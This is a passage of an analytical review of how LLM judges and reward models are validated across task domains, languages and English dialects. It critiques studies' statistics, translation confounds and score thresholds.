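LLM judges did better in a science validation. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared its judges with labels combined from five experts. The judges' kappas were 0.77 for memorisation (0.62 to 0.88 between pairs of experts), 0.82 for validity (0.82 to 0.91) and 0.84 for structure (0.74 to 0.90). The comparison slightly favours the judges, because they were measured against a combined label and each expert was measured against a single colleague.

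### One question in six domains

Agreement can also be almost the same in every domain. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, tested how language models treat two equally qualified people when asked to predict a decision or to make it. The scenarios covered hiring, criminal justice, customer service, housing, education and content moderation. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled each response as favouring the privileged person, the marginalised person or neither. A human annotator labelled 720 of the responses, 120 per domain, without seeing the judge's labels.

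Kappa was between 0.957 (content moderation) and 0.987 (hiring). Even this narrow range exaggerates the differences between domains, since the judge and the annotator agreed on 119 of 120 items in three domains and on 118 in the other three. Housing, education and content moderation had the same number of disagreements but kappas of 0.972, 0.962 and 0.957, because the proportions of the three labels differed between them.

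The main weakness is that the only annotator was one of the authors, who knew the study's hypotheses. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that this may have caused confirmation bias. Without a second annotator, there is also no measure of agreement between humans to compare with. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, also used as a judge, agreed with Claude on 96.7% to 100% of items, depending on the domain. The labels therefore probably don't reflect a quirk of one model family, though both models could make the same mistake.

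The uniform result is plausible because the judge had the same simple task in every domain. It compared two short outcomes, such as two penalties for loitering, without having to decide whether either was legally correct. If graders do equally well across subjects when the question stays the same, some of the gaps in other studies may come from differences in what graders have to assess rather than the subject matter.

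### A flattened clinical scale

Average agreement can hide errors that depend on the score. In the Clock Drawing Test, a screening test for cognitive impairment, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) compared language models that can read images with conventional vision models trained on scored drawings, using 597 test drawings, about 100 at each score.

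GPT-5's average error was 0.67 points, and 92% of its scores were within a point of the human score. The best vision model had an average error of 0.52 and was within a point 91% of the time. But GPT-5 underused both ends of the scale. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0. It gave a 4 to 60 of the 100 drawings that people had scored 5, and a 5 to only 22. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same pattern more strongly, and GPT-5 showed it again on a separate set of drawings from Thailand.

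Zhang and colleagues argue that such errors matter because the extremes are clinically the most important scores. But an error changes the screening result only if it crosses the threshold. The study counted a score of 3 or less as a sign of impairment, so scoring a 0 as a 1 or a 5 as a 4 would not change the result. If the threshold were between 4 and 5, GPT-5 would flag 78 of the 100 people with accurate drawings. Scoring 0s as 1s would also hide a patient's decline from 1 to 0.

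At the study's own threshold, the larger problem was that Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed most of the drawings that people had scored 4 or 5. They passed only 31% and 28% of these drawings, respectively, while GPT-5 passed 81%.

Better prompts reduced the flattening but didn't remove it. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 thirty scored examples, it recognised 52% of the best drawings, up from 22%, and 41% of the worst, up from 35%. Removing medical terms from the prompt made the results worse, which is evidence against the idea that the model was being cautious about diagnoses.

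GPT-5 seems not to have drawn the line between a 4 and a 5 where people do. It gave a 5 to 26 drawings that people had scored 4 and to 22 that people had scored 5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models have a built-in tendency to avoid extreme scores, partly because those 26 drawings show that GPT-5 was able to give a 5. But a grader that only tended to avoid 5s would still give them more often to drawings that deserved them. A difference in where the line falls fits the scores better, and would also explain why examples helped so much at the top of the scale.

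When a grader flattens scores toward the middle of the scale, comparisons of its accuracy between domains depend on the mix of cases in each. The grader will look more accurate in a domain where most cases fall in the middle than in one where many fall at the ends, even if it treats each case the same way in both.

### Do reward models favour some academic disciplines?

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* compares average rewards between academic disciplines and concludes that all eight reward models it tested are unfair to some groups. It defines a reward model as fair if it gives every group the same average reward when their texts are equally good. The texts were titles and abstracts from an online archive of research papers, 2,000 from each of eight disciplines, including physics, economics and computer science. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract,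 and the reward model scored the paper's real abstract as the answer.

The paper tested whether average rewards differed between disciplines with an F-statistic, which compares the variation between disciplines with the variation within them and is about 1 if the disciplines don't differ. It ranged from 70 to 518 across the models, so the differences were almost certainly not due to chance. With 16,000 abstracts, even tiny differences would be significant, but not all of these were tiny. The F-statistics imply that discipline accounted for 3% to 18% of the variance in rewards, depending on the model. For every model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines differed significantly.

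The differences are real, but they don't show that the reward models are unfair to groups of people. The "demographic groups" are disciplines, which the paper treats as occupations. An economist's requests to a chatbot may have little in common with economics abstracts, and the study included no users or preferences.

The paper also assumes, without measuring quality, that all the abstracts should receive full marks for attributes such as correctness and coherence because experts wrote them. But reward models also respond to features such as detail and clarity, and abstracts in one discipline may be shorter or more technical than in another. Titles may also reveal more about a paper's content in some disciplines than in others. One result suggests that the rewards don't simply track quality. The averages from five of the other reward models had correlations above 0.8 with those from Nemotron-4-340B-Reward,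 but the averages from Eurus-RM-7b had a correlation of −0.74, so Eurus and Nemotron can't both be ranking the disciplines by quality.

Even if the abstracts were equally good, their average rewards could differ harmlessly, because training on pairwise preferences leaves an arbitrary offset for each prompt. This objection is weaker for Nemotron and ArmoRM, which were trained at least partly on absolute ratings, which fix a level for each answer.

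The paper's claim that better reward models are fairer depends on an invalid calculation. To compare models with different scales, it divides the largest gap between disciplines by the model's average reward. Dividing by the average makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, such as weight. If a reward model gives two disciplines average rewards of 2 and 1, the gap is 67% of the overall average of 1.5. Adding 10 to every reward lowers that percentage to 9%, although the model still prefers the same answers. In the paper, this measure ranges from −112% to 263%, and the negative value arises only because one model's average reward was below zero.

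By this measure, the two best models on a standard leaderboard, Nemotron and ArmoRM, have the smallest gaps, at 12% and 10%. On the F-statistic, which doesn't change when every reward shifts by a constant, ArmoRM is still the lowest, but Nemotron is the second highest.

A better test would insert the same kinds of flaw, such as a conclusion that contradicts the results, into abstracts from every discipline and count how often each reward model prefers the original. The offsets would cancel because both versions answer the same prompt. If a model preferred the original 95% of the time in physics and 70% in economics, that would be evidence of unequal accuracy, provided experts found the flaws equally easy to spot in both fields.

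### Is it the grader, the cases or the labels?

Unreliable labels can make a perfect grader look more accurate in one domain than in another. Suppose people label answers as good or bad and make independent mistakes, 10% of the time in one domain and 20% in another. A grader that never errs would agree with one person's labels 90% of the time in the first domain and 80% in the second. Two people would agree with each other less often, 82% and 68% of the time. Agreement between people can therefore be used to estimate how noisy the labels are, but it does not limit how often a grader can agree with them.

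For scores, there is a standard correction. If raters are equally reliable and their errors are unrelated to one another's and to the judge's, then

correlation with quality = judge–human correlation ÷ √(human–human correlation)

where "quality" means whatever the raters' scores have in common. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, supply the numbers for this calculation. Five LLM judges scored 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, and the same three people scored every answer on the same rubrics. "Task quality" had verifiable requirements, while Mukherjee and colleagues considered the other two rubrics subjective. The last column applies the correction to their correlations.

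| Rubric | Two people | Judge and one person | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

Noisier labels explain only a small part of the gap, and harder answers can't explain it because the answers were the same for all three rubrics. The judges really were worse at predicting the subjective scores. They agreed with one another on linguistic acceptability about as well as people did (0.36), so a developer who checked only whether the judges agreed would not have noticed this.

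This design works only if the judge and the humans are compared with the same target. An average of several people's scores is easier to predict than one person's score. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared the judges with the average of all three people on task quality, the judges' correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.52, although the judges hadn't improved. The increase made them appear better than people, because the correlation between two people was 0.47.

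Another way to reduce label noise is to collect many ratings per item. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten language models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, with 120 combinations of model, prompt and scale for each task. On toxicity, 83% of the combinations had an average error of more than half a point on a seven-point scale, compared with 3% on sentiment. They suggest that toxicity is more subjective, since people agreed less about it. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.68 for toxicity and 0.86 for sentiment.

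But the judges were compared with average human scores, taken over 15 raters for toxicity and 10 for sentiment. If α is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average over *k* raters is *k*α / (1 + (*k* − 1)α), which gives 0.97 for toxicity and 0.98 for sentiment. These are nearly equal, so noise in the averages can't explain much of the difference. Longer prompts with scoring instructions and examples brought the judges closer to people on toxicity but hardly mattered for sentiment, so the judges may have had a different idea from the raters of what, say, a 5 for toxicity means.

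The same study also had judges check answers to difficult exam questions, and measured their accuracy at 96.5%. But for 553 of the 600 questions, the label treated as correct was the one that at least 90% of the judge designs had chosen, so any mistake that nearly all of them shared counted as correct. The result therefore doesn't show that judges are better at checking answers than at rating toxicity.

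Restricting the comparison to cases on which people agree can also help separate a grader's errors from the difficulty of the task. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used an LLM judge to label how chatbots respond when a user disagrees with them. For a four-way label of what happened to the chatbot's original claim, kappa was 0.52 between the judge and a person and 0.54 between two people. According to the paper, this suggests that the distinction is hard for everyone, not specifically for the judge. Yet where both people had chosen the same label, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time, against 84% to 96% for the other kinds of label, so it had trouble even with cases that people found clear. When the four options were reduced to whether the chatbot kept or dropped its claim, the judge matched 85.2% of those cases.

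This method removes difficult cases, and it may remove more of them in one domain than in another. Huang and colleagues' legal benchmark has this problem because it includes only pairs on which a person agreed with the automatic preference. If its labels had been one annotator's unfiltered choices, the 65% human agreement on analysis would limit a grader's accuracy to about 77%, assuming annotators make mistakes independently. Claude reached 87%, presumably because the filter had removed many of the contested pairs.

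A grader's accuracy is harder to separate from the difficulty of the cases here, since different domains contain different cases, but running several graders on the same cases helps. In the legal benchmark, GPT-5.5 was slightly more accurate than Claude on knowledge and analysis but 14.5 points less accurate on decisions, which include predicting sentences and judgments. Skywork did better on writing than on knowledge, while both general models did the reverse. If decisions were just harder or their labels noisier, all three graders should have done worse on them. Different graders are weakest in different domains, so validating one model doesn't validate its replacement.

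Huang and colleagues also tested Claude with a reference answer, keeping the cases and labels the same. Its accuracy rose from 81.4% to 90.1% on understanding and from 87.5% to 96.1% on decisions, but only from 82.7% to 85.5% on writing. Many of Claude's mistakes on understanding and decisions came from not knowing the right answer, so a developer who has reference answers can largely fix them. Its weakness on writing must have some other cause. GPT-4o's accuracy on writing fell slightly with a reference answer, from 68.6% to 65.3%.

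## Are graders equally accurate across languages?

Languages are in one respect easier to compare than task domains, because researchers can translate the same answers and keep the cases almost constant. They can also check, without native speakers, whether a grader gives every translation the same verdict, though this tests the grader's consistency rather than its accuracy.

### Agreement, consistency and preference

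Studies of multilingual graders ask different questions under similar titles.

| Question | Comparison | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the grader agree with native speakers? | Grader's and native speakers' ratings of the same answers, in each language | Whether the cases or the raters differ between languages |
| Does it judge translated copies alike? | Grader's verdicts on parallel versions | Whether the verdicts are right |
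| Does it favour one language? | Grader's choices between answers in two languages | How well it judges within either language |

Only the comparison with native speakers tests validity directly. But each language usually has its own raters, so a grader may look worse in Bengali because the Bengali raters were stricter or disagreed more.

Translated copies avoid that problem. If the translation is faithful and the right verdict doesn't depend on the language, a judge that gives different verdicts in two languages must be wrong in at least one of them. A judge that changes 12% of its yes-or-no verdicts between two languages must therefore be wrong at least 6% of the time, averaged across the two languages. It could be wrong far more often, because it may make the same mistake in both.

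Researchers usually measure consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters and here treats each language as a rater. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), a judge had a kappa of 0.55 and an accuracy of 56% on a set of exam questions. On a set of story endings, its kappa was lower, at 0.24, but its accuracy was higher, at 74%.

Translation errors can make even a perfect judge look inconsistent and less accurate in the translated language. If the translator fixes a mistake in the worse answer, for example, the two answers may become equally good. A perfect judge would then change its verdict, which would no longer match the original label. Even faithful translations keep the subject matter of the original, so a judge that does well on American questions translated into Hindi could still do badly on the questions Hindi speakers ask.

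*Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (Chung and Freienthal, 2026) avoided translation by generating dialogues under matched conditions in three Finno-Ugric languages. LLM judges' ratings of grammar and fluency were stable across the languages, but their ratings of coherence weren't. The coherence comparison is valid only if the model wrote equally coherent dialogues in all three languages.

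### The same verdict in 25 languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five judges parallel texts from five tasks, covering 25 languages in all. The judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use. The judges marked each answer correct or incorrect, or graded it from 1 to 5.

Fu and Liu put the average Fleiss' kappa at about 0.3, but the values they list for each judge and task average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. Consistency with English was lowest in languages with little training text. For question answering, kappa between English and Spanish or German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61, while for mathematics Llama's kappa between English and Telugu was 0.002. Neither Aya's multilingual training nor a larger model reliably improved consistency. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised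 its kappa on question answering from 0.25 to 0.32.

These figures make the judges look less consistent than they were. Every answer was a human-written reference, so the right verdict was always "correct", and kappa is very low when nearly all verdicts are the same. The share of "correct" verdicts and the kappa together imply how often a judge gave the same verdict in two languages:

| Judge and task | "Correct" verdicts | Same verdict in two languages | Fleiss' kappa |
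|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question answering | 97.7% | 96% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, question answering | 92.0% | 91% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 79% | 0.54 |

GPT-4o's verdicts on summaries had the highest kappa in the study, yet they changed between languages about five times as often as GPT-3.5's verdicts on question answering. This mismatch between kappa and how often verdicts change may also affect the comparison between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages.

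The design also can't show whether a judge would catch a wrong answer, because every answer was correct and a judge that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

### From English to Chinese

Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, tested four judges on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes wrong answers. LLMBar has 419 instructions, each with two answers and a label for the one that follows the instruction better. In Yin's protocol, Judge-LS, GPT-4.1 Mini produced two new versions of each item, one in Chinese and one in a mixture of Chinese and English, under instructions to preserve every mistake. The judges then compared each pair of answers in both orders. The accuracy figures below give half credit for a tie.

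| Judge | English | Chinese | Mixed | Verdicts changed, English to Chinese | Verdicts changed by answer order, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 14.4% | 15.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 11.1% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 11.1% | 9.3% |

The judges changed 10.7% to 12.9% of their verdicts between English and the mixed version. As the last column shows, swapping the order of two English answers changed about as many verdicts as translating them into Chinese did, so much of the apparent sensitivity to language may be general instability on close cases. Answer order also mattered more outside English, changing an average of 14.9% of verdicts in Chinese and 18.1% in the mixed version, compared with 12.1% in English.

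Instability alone wouldn't explain why accuracy fell for all four judges. If ties count as wrong, Yin's figures imply that switching the comparisons to Chinese changed GPT-4.1 Mini's judgments from right to wrong in about 10% of cases and from wrong to right in only 4%. It was wrong in both languages in another 18%, and a consistency check would not have detected any of those errors.

Some of the fall may come from the translations. Only the English items were originals, and no bilingual reviewer systematically checked the translations. An automatic check flagged 19 items with signs of problems, such as missing text or changed numbers. After those items were removed, the judges still changed 9.1% to 13.8% of their verdicts. However, the check can't detect when the translator corrected a mistake in the original text.

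The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4.1 Mini's 14.4% (12.2% to 17.0%) is probably too narrow, because Yin counted the two orders of each pair as independent observations. The tests that found a significant loss of accuracy for every judge have the same problem, which matters most for DeepSeek because its losses were smallest.

### Do judges favour answers in English?

A judge can be more accurate in English without preferring English answers. To test for preference, Yin had each of four judges compare the better English answer with its Chinese translation, where the ideal verdict is a tie. DeepSeek called a tie in 97.5% of comparisons and Claude in 82.3%, with the other two in between. When the judges picked a winner, all four chose Chinese more often than English. Claude chose Chinese in 15.0% of comparisons and English in 2.6%.

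*Fairness or Fluency?* reached nearly the opposite conclusion after testing seven judges on English and 14 other languages. Each judge chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to an exam question, with one answer in English and the other in another language. The paper measured preference for English as the judge's accuracy when the correct answer was in English minus its accuracy when the correct answer was in the other language. When the question was in English, most judges favoured English answers. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus, a judge trained on several languages, almost always favoured the other language.

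The studies used different judges and languages, but whether judges could call a tie probably matters too. Yin's judges could, while those in *Fairness or Fluency?* had to pick a winner. As with the forced rankings of job applicants, a judge that must choose between two answers it can't separate on quality has to use something else, such as the language. So a developer who needs a winner for every comparison should worry more about language preference than Yin's results suggest.

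### Accuracy outside English

*Fairness or Fluency?* also tested the judges on pairs in which both answers were in the same language. The questions came from MMMLU, a professional translation of an English multiple-choice exam, so the correct answers were known. Accuracy was highest in European languages, lower in Asian ones and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, where two judges scored close to chance. The amount of training text can't be the whole reason, because the judges did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese, even though the paper classes those two as better resourced.

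The gap between languages was smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology, business and economics. A single accuracy figure for Swahili would hide these differences between subjects. A judge has to know the answer to an exam question to pick the right one, so these results don't show how well the judges would assess an essay or a piece of advice in Swahili.

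For reward models, the usual test is M-RewardBench, which translates RewardBench, an English benchmark, into more than twenty languages. A reward model has to score the better of two responses higher, in ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. *mR3* (2025), which introduces a family of multilingual reward models, gives these results for an existing one, Nemotron-Multilingual-49B:

| Benchmark | Accuracy |
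|---|---|
| RewardBench (English) | 89.6% |
| M-RewardBench (translated) | 89.0% |
| MM-Eval (multilingual) | 76.3% |
| IndoPref (Indonesian) | 68.4% |

In the first two rows, the reward model seems to work almost as well in other languages as in English. Its lower scores on the other two benchmarks don't prove that it is worse outside English, because those benchmarks contain different cases that may be harder. They do show that a high score on translated English material doesn't guarantee a high score elsewhere. A model's English score is also a poor predictor of its rank in other languages. An earlier family of reward models trained only on English data scored highest on RewardBench but fell behind on the multilingual tests.

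The M-RewardBench figure is an average over languages, which can hide differences between them. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) report that one version of the reward model Skywork ranked 93% of pairs correctly on safety questions in English and 87% in Ukrainian.

### One threshold in 23 languages

The larger difference between English and Ukrainian was in the level of the scores. Zhou and colleagues used the median score across all languages as a pass mark, and Skywork gave passing scores to 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. In one case, the user asked why free speech leads to hate speech. Skywork correctly preferred the response that questioned this premise in both languages. But it scored the response that accepted the premise at −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so only the Ukrainian version passed.

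Zhou and colleagues tested four reward models and four LLM judges on parallel responses in 23 languages. On a scale of 1 to 5, the judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between the most generously and most strictly scored languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to score highest and English, Italian and French lowest. The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with less text online, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between a language's average score and its share of web pages.

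Pairwise accuracy can't detect such a shift. In most reward models, the shift could come from the arbitrary offsets that preference training leaves in the scores. That explanation doesn't apply to the LLM judges, because they scored responses against a written scale. But the judges, unlike the reward models, used rubrics written in the same language as the responses, so differences between the translated rubrics may account for part of their shift.

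Zhou and colleagues suggest that less familiar languages get higher scores because graders are more lenient when they are uncertain. Their main measure of uncertainty is how improbable the whole response is under a language model, and its average for each language had a correlation of 0.81 with the reward models' scores. But this measure adds up over tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, and the average per token was nearly the same in every language. The differences between languages therefore came largely from the number of tokens, and the reward models may just have given higher scores to texts that split into more of them. Other measures that don't use token probabilities also rose with the scores, which supports the original explanation. The evidence against it is that less probable chat responses within a single language tended to get lower scores, and that language still predicted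 scores after Zhou and colleagues controlled for improbability.

If a developer filters for safety by applying one threshold to such scores, harmful text may pass more easily in Ukrainian than in English. However, the pass rates cover acceptable and unacceptable responses together, so the 44-point gap doesn't measure the difference in how much harmful text is missed. Reward models also aren't dedicated safety classifiers. In a 2024 study by Prannaya Gupta and colleagues, safety classifiers performed worse on Hindi test cases than on English ones. The same year, Gianluca Nogara and colleagues reported that Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, wrongly rated German text as more toxic. A direct test would compare how much harmful text passes and how much harmless text the classifier blocks in each language, at the threshold in use.

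Subtracting a constant from each language's scores reduced the gap in pass rates by 61% on average. The rest of the gap remained because the spread of scores also differed between languages and some responses gained more from translation than others. Setting a separate threshold for each language also requires software to identify the language, and that software can make mistakes when a text mixes two languages.

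### The language of the instructions

A developer might try to improve a multilingual judge by translating its instructions. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tested this and eight other prompting strategies on four judges and 27 languages, collecting more than a million scores. The strategy alone explained 1.2% of the variance in scores, the choice of judge explained 8.7%, and the interaction between them explained 5.6%, so a strategy's effect depended heavily on which judge used it.

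Translated instructions are a clear example of this. The table gives the average change in score compared with basic English instructions and the correlation with human ratings of translations into African languages. The English instructions in the third column also told the judge not to penalise other languages.

| Judge | Change in score with translated instructions | Correlation, English instructions | Correlation, translated instructions |
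|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | −0.32 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.83 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −0.10 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Translating the instructions made Gemma agree slightly more with people and Aya much less, although Aya was built for multilingual use. With the Yoruba instructions, Aya's scores fell by 2.16 points on a five-point scale. Native speakers had checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, so poor wording may have contributed. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same Yoruba instructions raised Gemma's scores by 0.76 and hardly changed the two Qwen models' scores.

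The correlations are the study's best evidence on validity outside English, because the other human ratings covered only English texts. They pool 11 African languages, so they can't show whether a judge works in Hausa but fails in Ewe. Most of the other scores are for human-written reference answers, as in Fu and Liu's study. Mehrabi and colleagues also found that asking the judge to reason step by step was the most consistent strategy across languages but didn't agree best with people.

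Mehrabi and colleagues' results may help explain a contradiction in the literature. *Fairness or Fluency?* cites several studies in which judges gave lower scores to languages with little training text, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that judges gave these languages higher scores. In Mehrabi and colleagues' data, the direction of the difference depended on the prompt. English had a disadvantage of 0.13 points against the low-resource languages with the English instructions in the table, but an advantage of 0.21 points with step-by-step reasoning. Most of that advantage came from mathematics, where there were only eight problems per language.

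Studies may also disagree because the answers they use differ in quality. A judge that is weak in a language may give every answer in it a middling score, which is too low for good answers and too high for bad ones. The judge would then appear too strict in a study that uses only reference answers and too lenient in one with many bad answers.

### How often do researchers check each language?

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Doğruöz, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges on multiple languages or on low-resource languages, all from the main archive of language-processing research. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language. According to the review's paper-by-paper listing, at least 14 made this comparison in every language they used. Five made it in only some of their languages, including two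 that made it only in English, and three reported a combined figure without saying which languages it included.

Among the papers with no such comparison, one used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified this by citing earlier work on the model's multilingual ability. Another used a judge in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yoruba, and treated its preferences as correct. A third had three judges score answers in Yoruba.

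The studies that did check suggest that this is risky. In one that Doğruöz and colleagues summarise, Ishaan Watts and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human raters in ten Indian languages. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.49 when the judge compared two answers and 0.31 when it scored them individually. Agreement on individual scores was especially low in Bengali and Odia. In another study, by María Andrea Cruz Blandón and colleagues, GPT-4o mini agreed best with people in English, but Qwen was slightly ahead in German, Spanish and French, so a developer who picked the judge on English data would not have picked the best one for those languages.

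Doğruöz and colleagues recommend validating a judge in every language where it will be used and stating which languages remain unchecked. They want people to rate at least a small sample in each low-resource language, and researchers to report confidence estimates and the raters' language skills. They also advise using more than one judge, keeping conventional metrics where those work just as well, and testing cultural knowledge separately from language ability.

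A small sample will reveal only large failures. If a judge agrees with native speakers on 80 of 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval for its agreement rate runs from about 71% to 87%. An evaluator needs about 200 labelled answers in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% agreement in English to 80% in another language.

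## Do reward models judge dialects of English alike?

Changing an answer's dialect can leave most of its words intact, so its meaning should be easier to preserve than in translation. Linguists use this in matched-guise experiments, where they present one message in two varieties of a language and attribute any difference in people's judgements to the variety. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) applies the design to ten language models and three kinds of judgement about housing. All ten penalised African American English and Nigerian Pidgin relative to Standard American English. But those were social judgements, and a model that is prejudiced against a speaker may still pick the better of two answers, so grading needs to be tested separately.

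### Seventeen reward models on one benchmark

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on African American English, which they call African American Language, a variety with its own grammar and sound patterns spoken by Black people in the US and Canada. They took the 1,843 RewardBench items that contained no code and used rules to translate each item's prompt and both answers into the dialect. Ten rules changed the grammar, so that "What is identity theft?" became "What identity theft?", and ten more changed spellings to reflect pronunciation.

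All 17 reward models ranked the answers less accurately in the translated version. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 points, from 78% to 74%, and the largest drop was 7 points.

Because every model judged the same items twice, Mire and colleagues could use McNemar's test, which counts only the items where the outcome changed. If *b* items go from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right, the test statistic is

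(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

and it has to exceed about 3.8 to be significant at the 5% level. A 4-point loss on 1,843 items is a net loss of 74. If a model loses 174 items and gains 100, the statistic is 20. If it loses 774 and gains 700, the net loss is the same but the statistic is only 3.7, because a model that changes its verdicts so often could easily lose 74 by chance.

Seventeen tests at the 5% level would produce about one false positive on average even if dialect made no difference, so Mire and colleagues applied the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance when there are more tests. The loss remained significant for 12 of the 17 models. The other five lost only 1 or 2 points.

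### Why accuracy says more than average reward

A reward model may give dialect text lower rewards on average and still rank the answers in the same order, as with an offset between languages. Lower accuracy means that its ranking agrees less often with the benchmark's labels. This is differential validity, provided the labels are still correct after translation.

Mire and colleagues measured both. The table shows six of the models they tested. Preference is the average reward for standard text minus the average for dialect text, in standard deviations, so a negative number means the dialect text scored higher on average.

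| Reward model | Accuracy, standard | Change in dialect | Preference, machine-translated pairs | Preference, human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral 7B | 79% | −2 (not significant) | +1.03 | +0.08 |
| Eurus 7B | 80% | −4 | +0.98 | +0.16 |
| InternLM2 20B | 89% | −4 | +0.78 | −0.05 |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 82% | −7 | +0.49 | +0.33 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 74% | −5 | +0.47 | −0.65 |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | 70% | −6 | +0.44 | +0.34 |

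RM-Mistral had the strongest preference for standard text on the translated benchmark, but its loss of accuracy wasn't significant, while Qwen1.5 had the weakest preference and lost 6 points of accuracy. Across all 17 models, the correlation between strength of preference and loss of accuracy was about −0.2, so an auditor who looked only at average rewards would have learned almost nothing about which models ranked dialect answers inaccurately.

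### Is it the dialect or the translation?

On the machine-translated benchmark, every model scored standard English higher, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets in African American English matched with standard English versions written for comparison. Effect sizes on these pairs ranged from −0.65 to +0.34. Six models scored the standard version significantly higher, nine scored the dialect version significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference.

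One possible reason for the difference is the direction of translation. The benchmark's dialect text was converted from standard English, while the tweets were originally in dialect and were converted to standard English. A reward model that simply scores original text higher than converted text would look biased against the dialect on the benchmark and towards it on the tweets.

The tweets are also odd inputs for a reward model. They aren't answers to anything, so Mire and colleagues left the prompt empty. This may matter most for the five models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that adjusts a language model on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. The implied reward for a text is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model. It isn't clear what that ratio measures when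 the prompt is empty, and the three strongest preferences for dialect tweets all came from DPO models.

A second measure of preference gave mixed results on both sets. Mire and colleagues used a classifier to estimate how closely each text resembled African American English and correlated that estimate with the reward. On the translated benchmark, 11 models gave significantly lower rewards to texts closer to the dialect, and five gave higher ones. On the human-written pairs, nine gave lower rewards and eight gave higher ones. The correlation compares texts with different content, so I would expect the paired comparison to be more reliable if not for the translations.

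 Qwen1.5, for example, preferred the standard version within pairs but gave higher rewards to texts that resembled the dialect.

The translations have obvious faults. When Black linguistics students and other speakers of the dialect checked the rules on other texts, they approved most of the grammar changes and said the respellings kept the meaning, but rated the respelled posts only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. In the examples Mire and colleagues print, "types of financial crimes" became "tops of financial crimes", and "lift each other up" became "lift eat otha up". Translation raised the classifier's score for the better answers only from 0.06 to 0.10, while dialect texts written by people scored 0.39.

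Such faults can affect accuracy because they damage one answer more than the other. In one item, the user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The better answer is a polite refusal several sentences long, and the worse one is "1234". The rules changed many words in the refusal but left the number as it was. A reward model that gives the refusal 2 points and the number 1, then takes off 1.5 points for odd spelling, would prefer the number. It would do the same if the refusal were full of typing errors. In four of the eight failures that Mire and colleagues print, the worse answer is a number or a one-line refusal. But the models with the strongest preference for standard text didn't lose the most accuracy, as they should have if this were the main cause.

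Rewriting the benchmark without changing the dialect also lowers accuracy. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) had a language model paraphrase RewardBench items and separately added typing errors. InternLM2 20B, which lost 4 points in Mire and colleagues' test, lost 8 points on the paraphrases and 6 when a letter was missing from 30% of the words. The two studies used slightly different items, and a paraphrase can make a label wrong too, for instance by improving the worse answer. Still, a 4-point loss is no larger than the loss from ordinary rewording, so it isn't good evidence of a problem specific to African American English. A general weakness with unfamiliar wording would leave speakers no better off, but it would need a different fix.

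### Replies in the user's dialect

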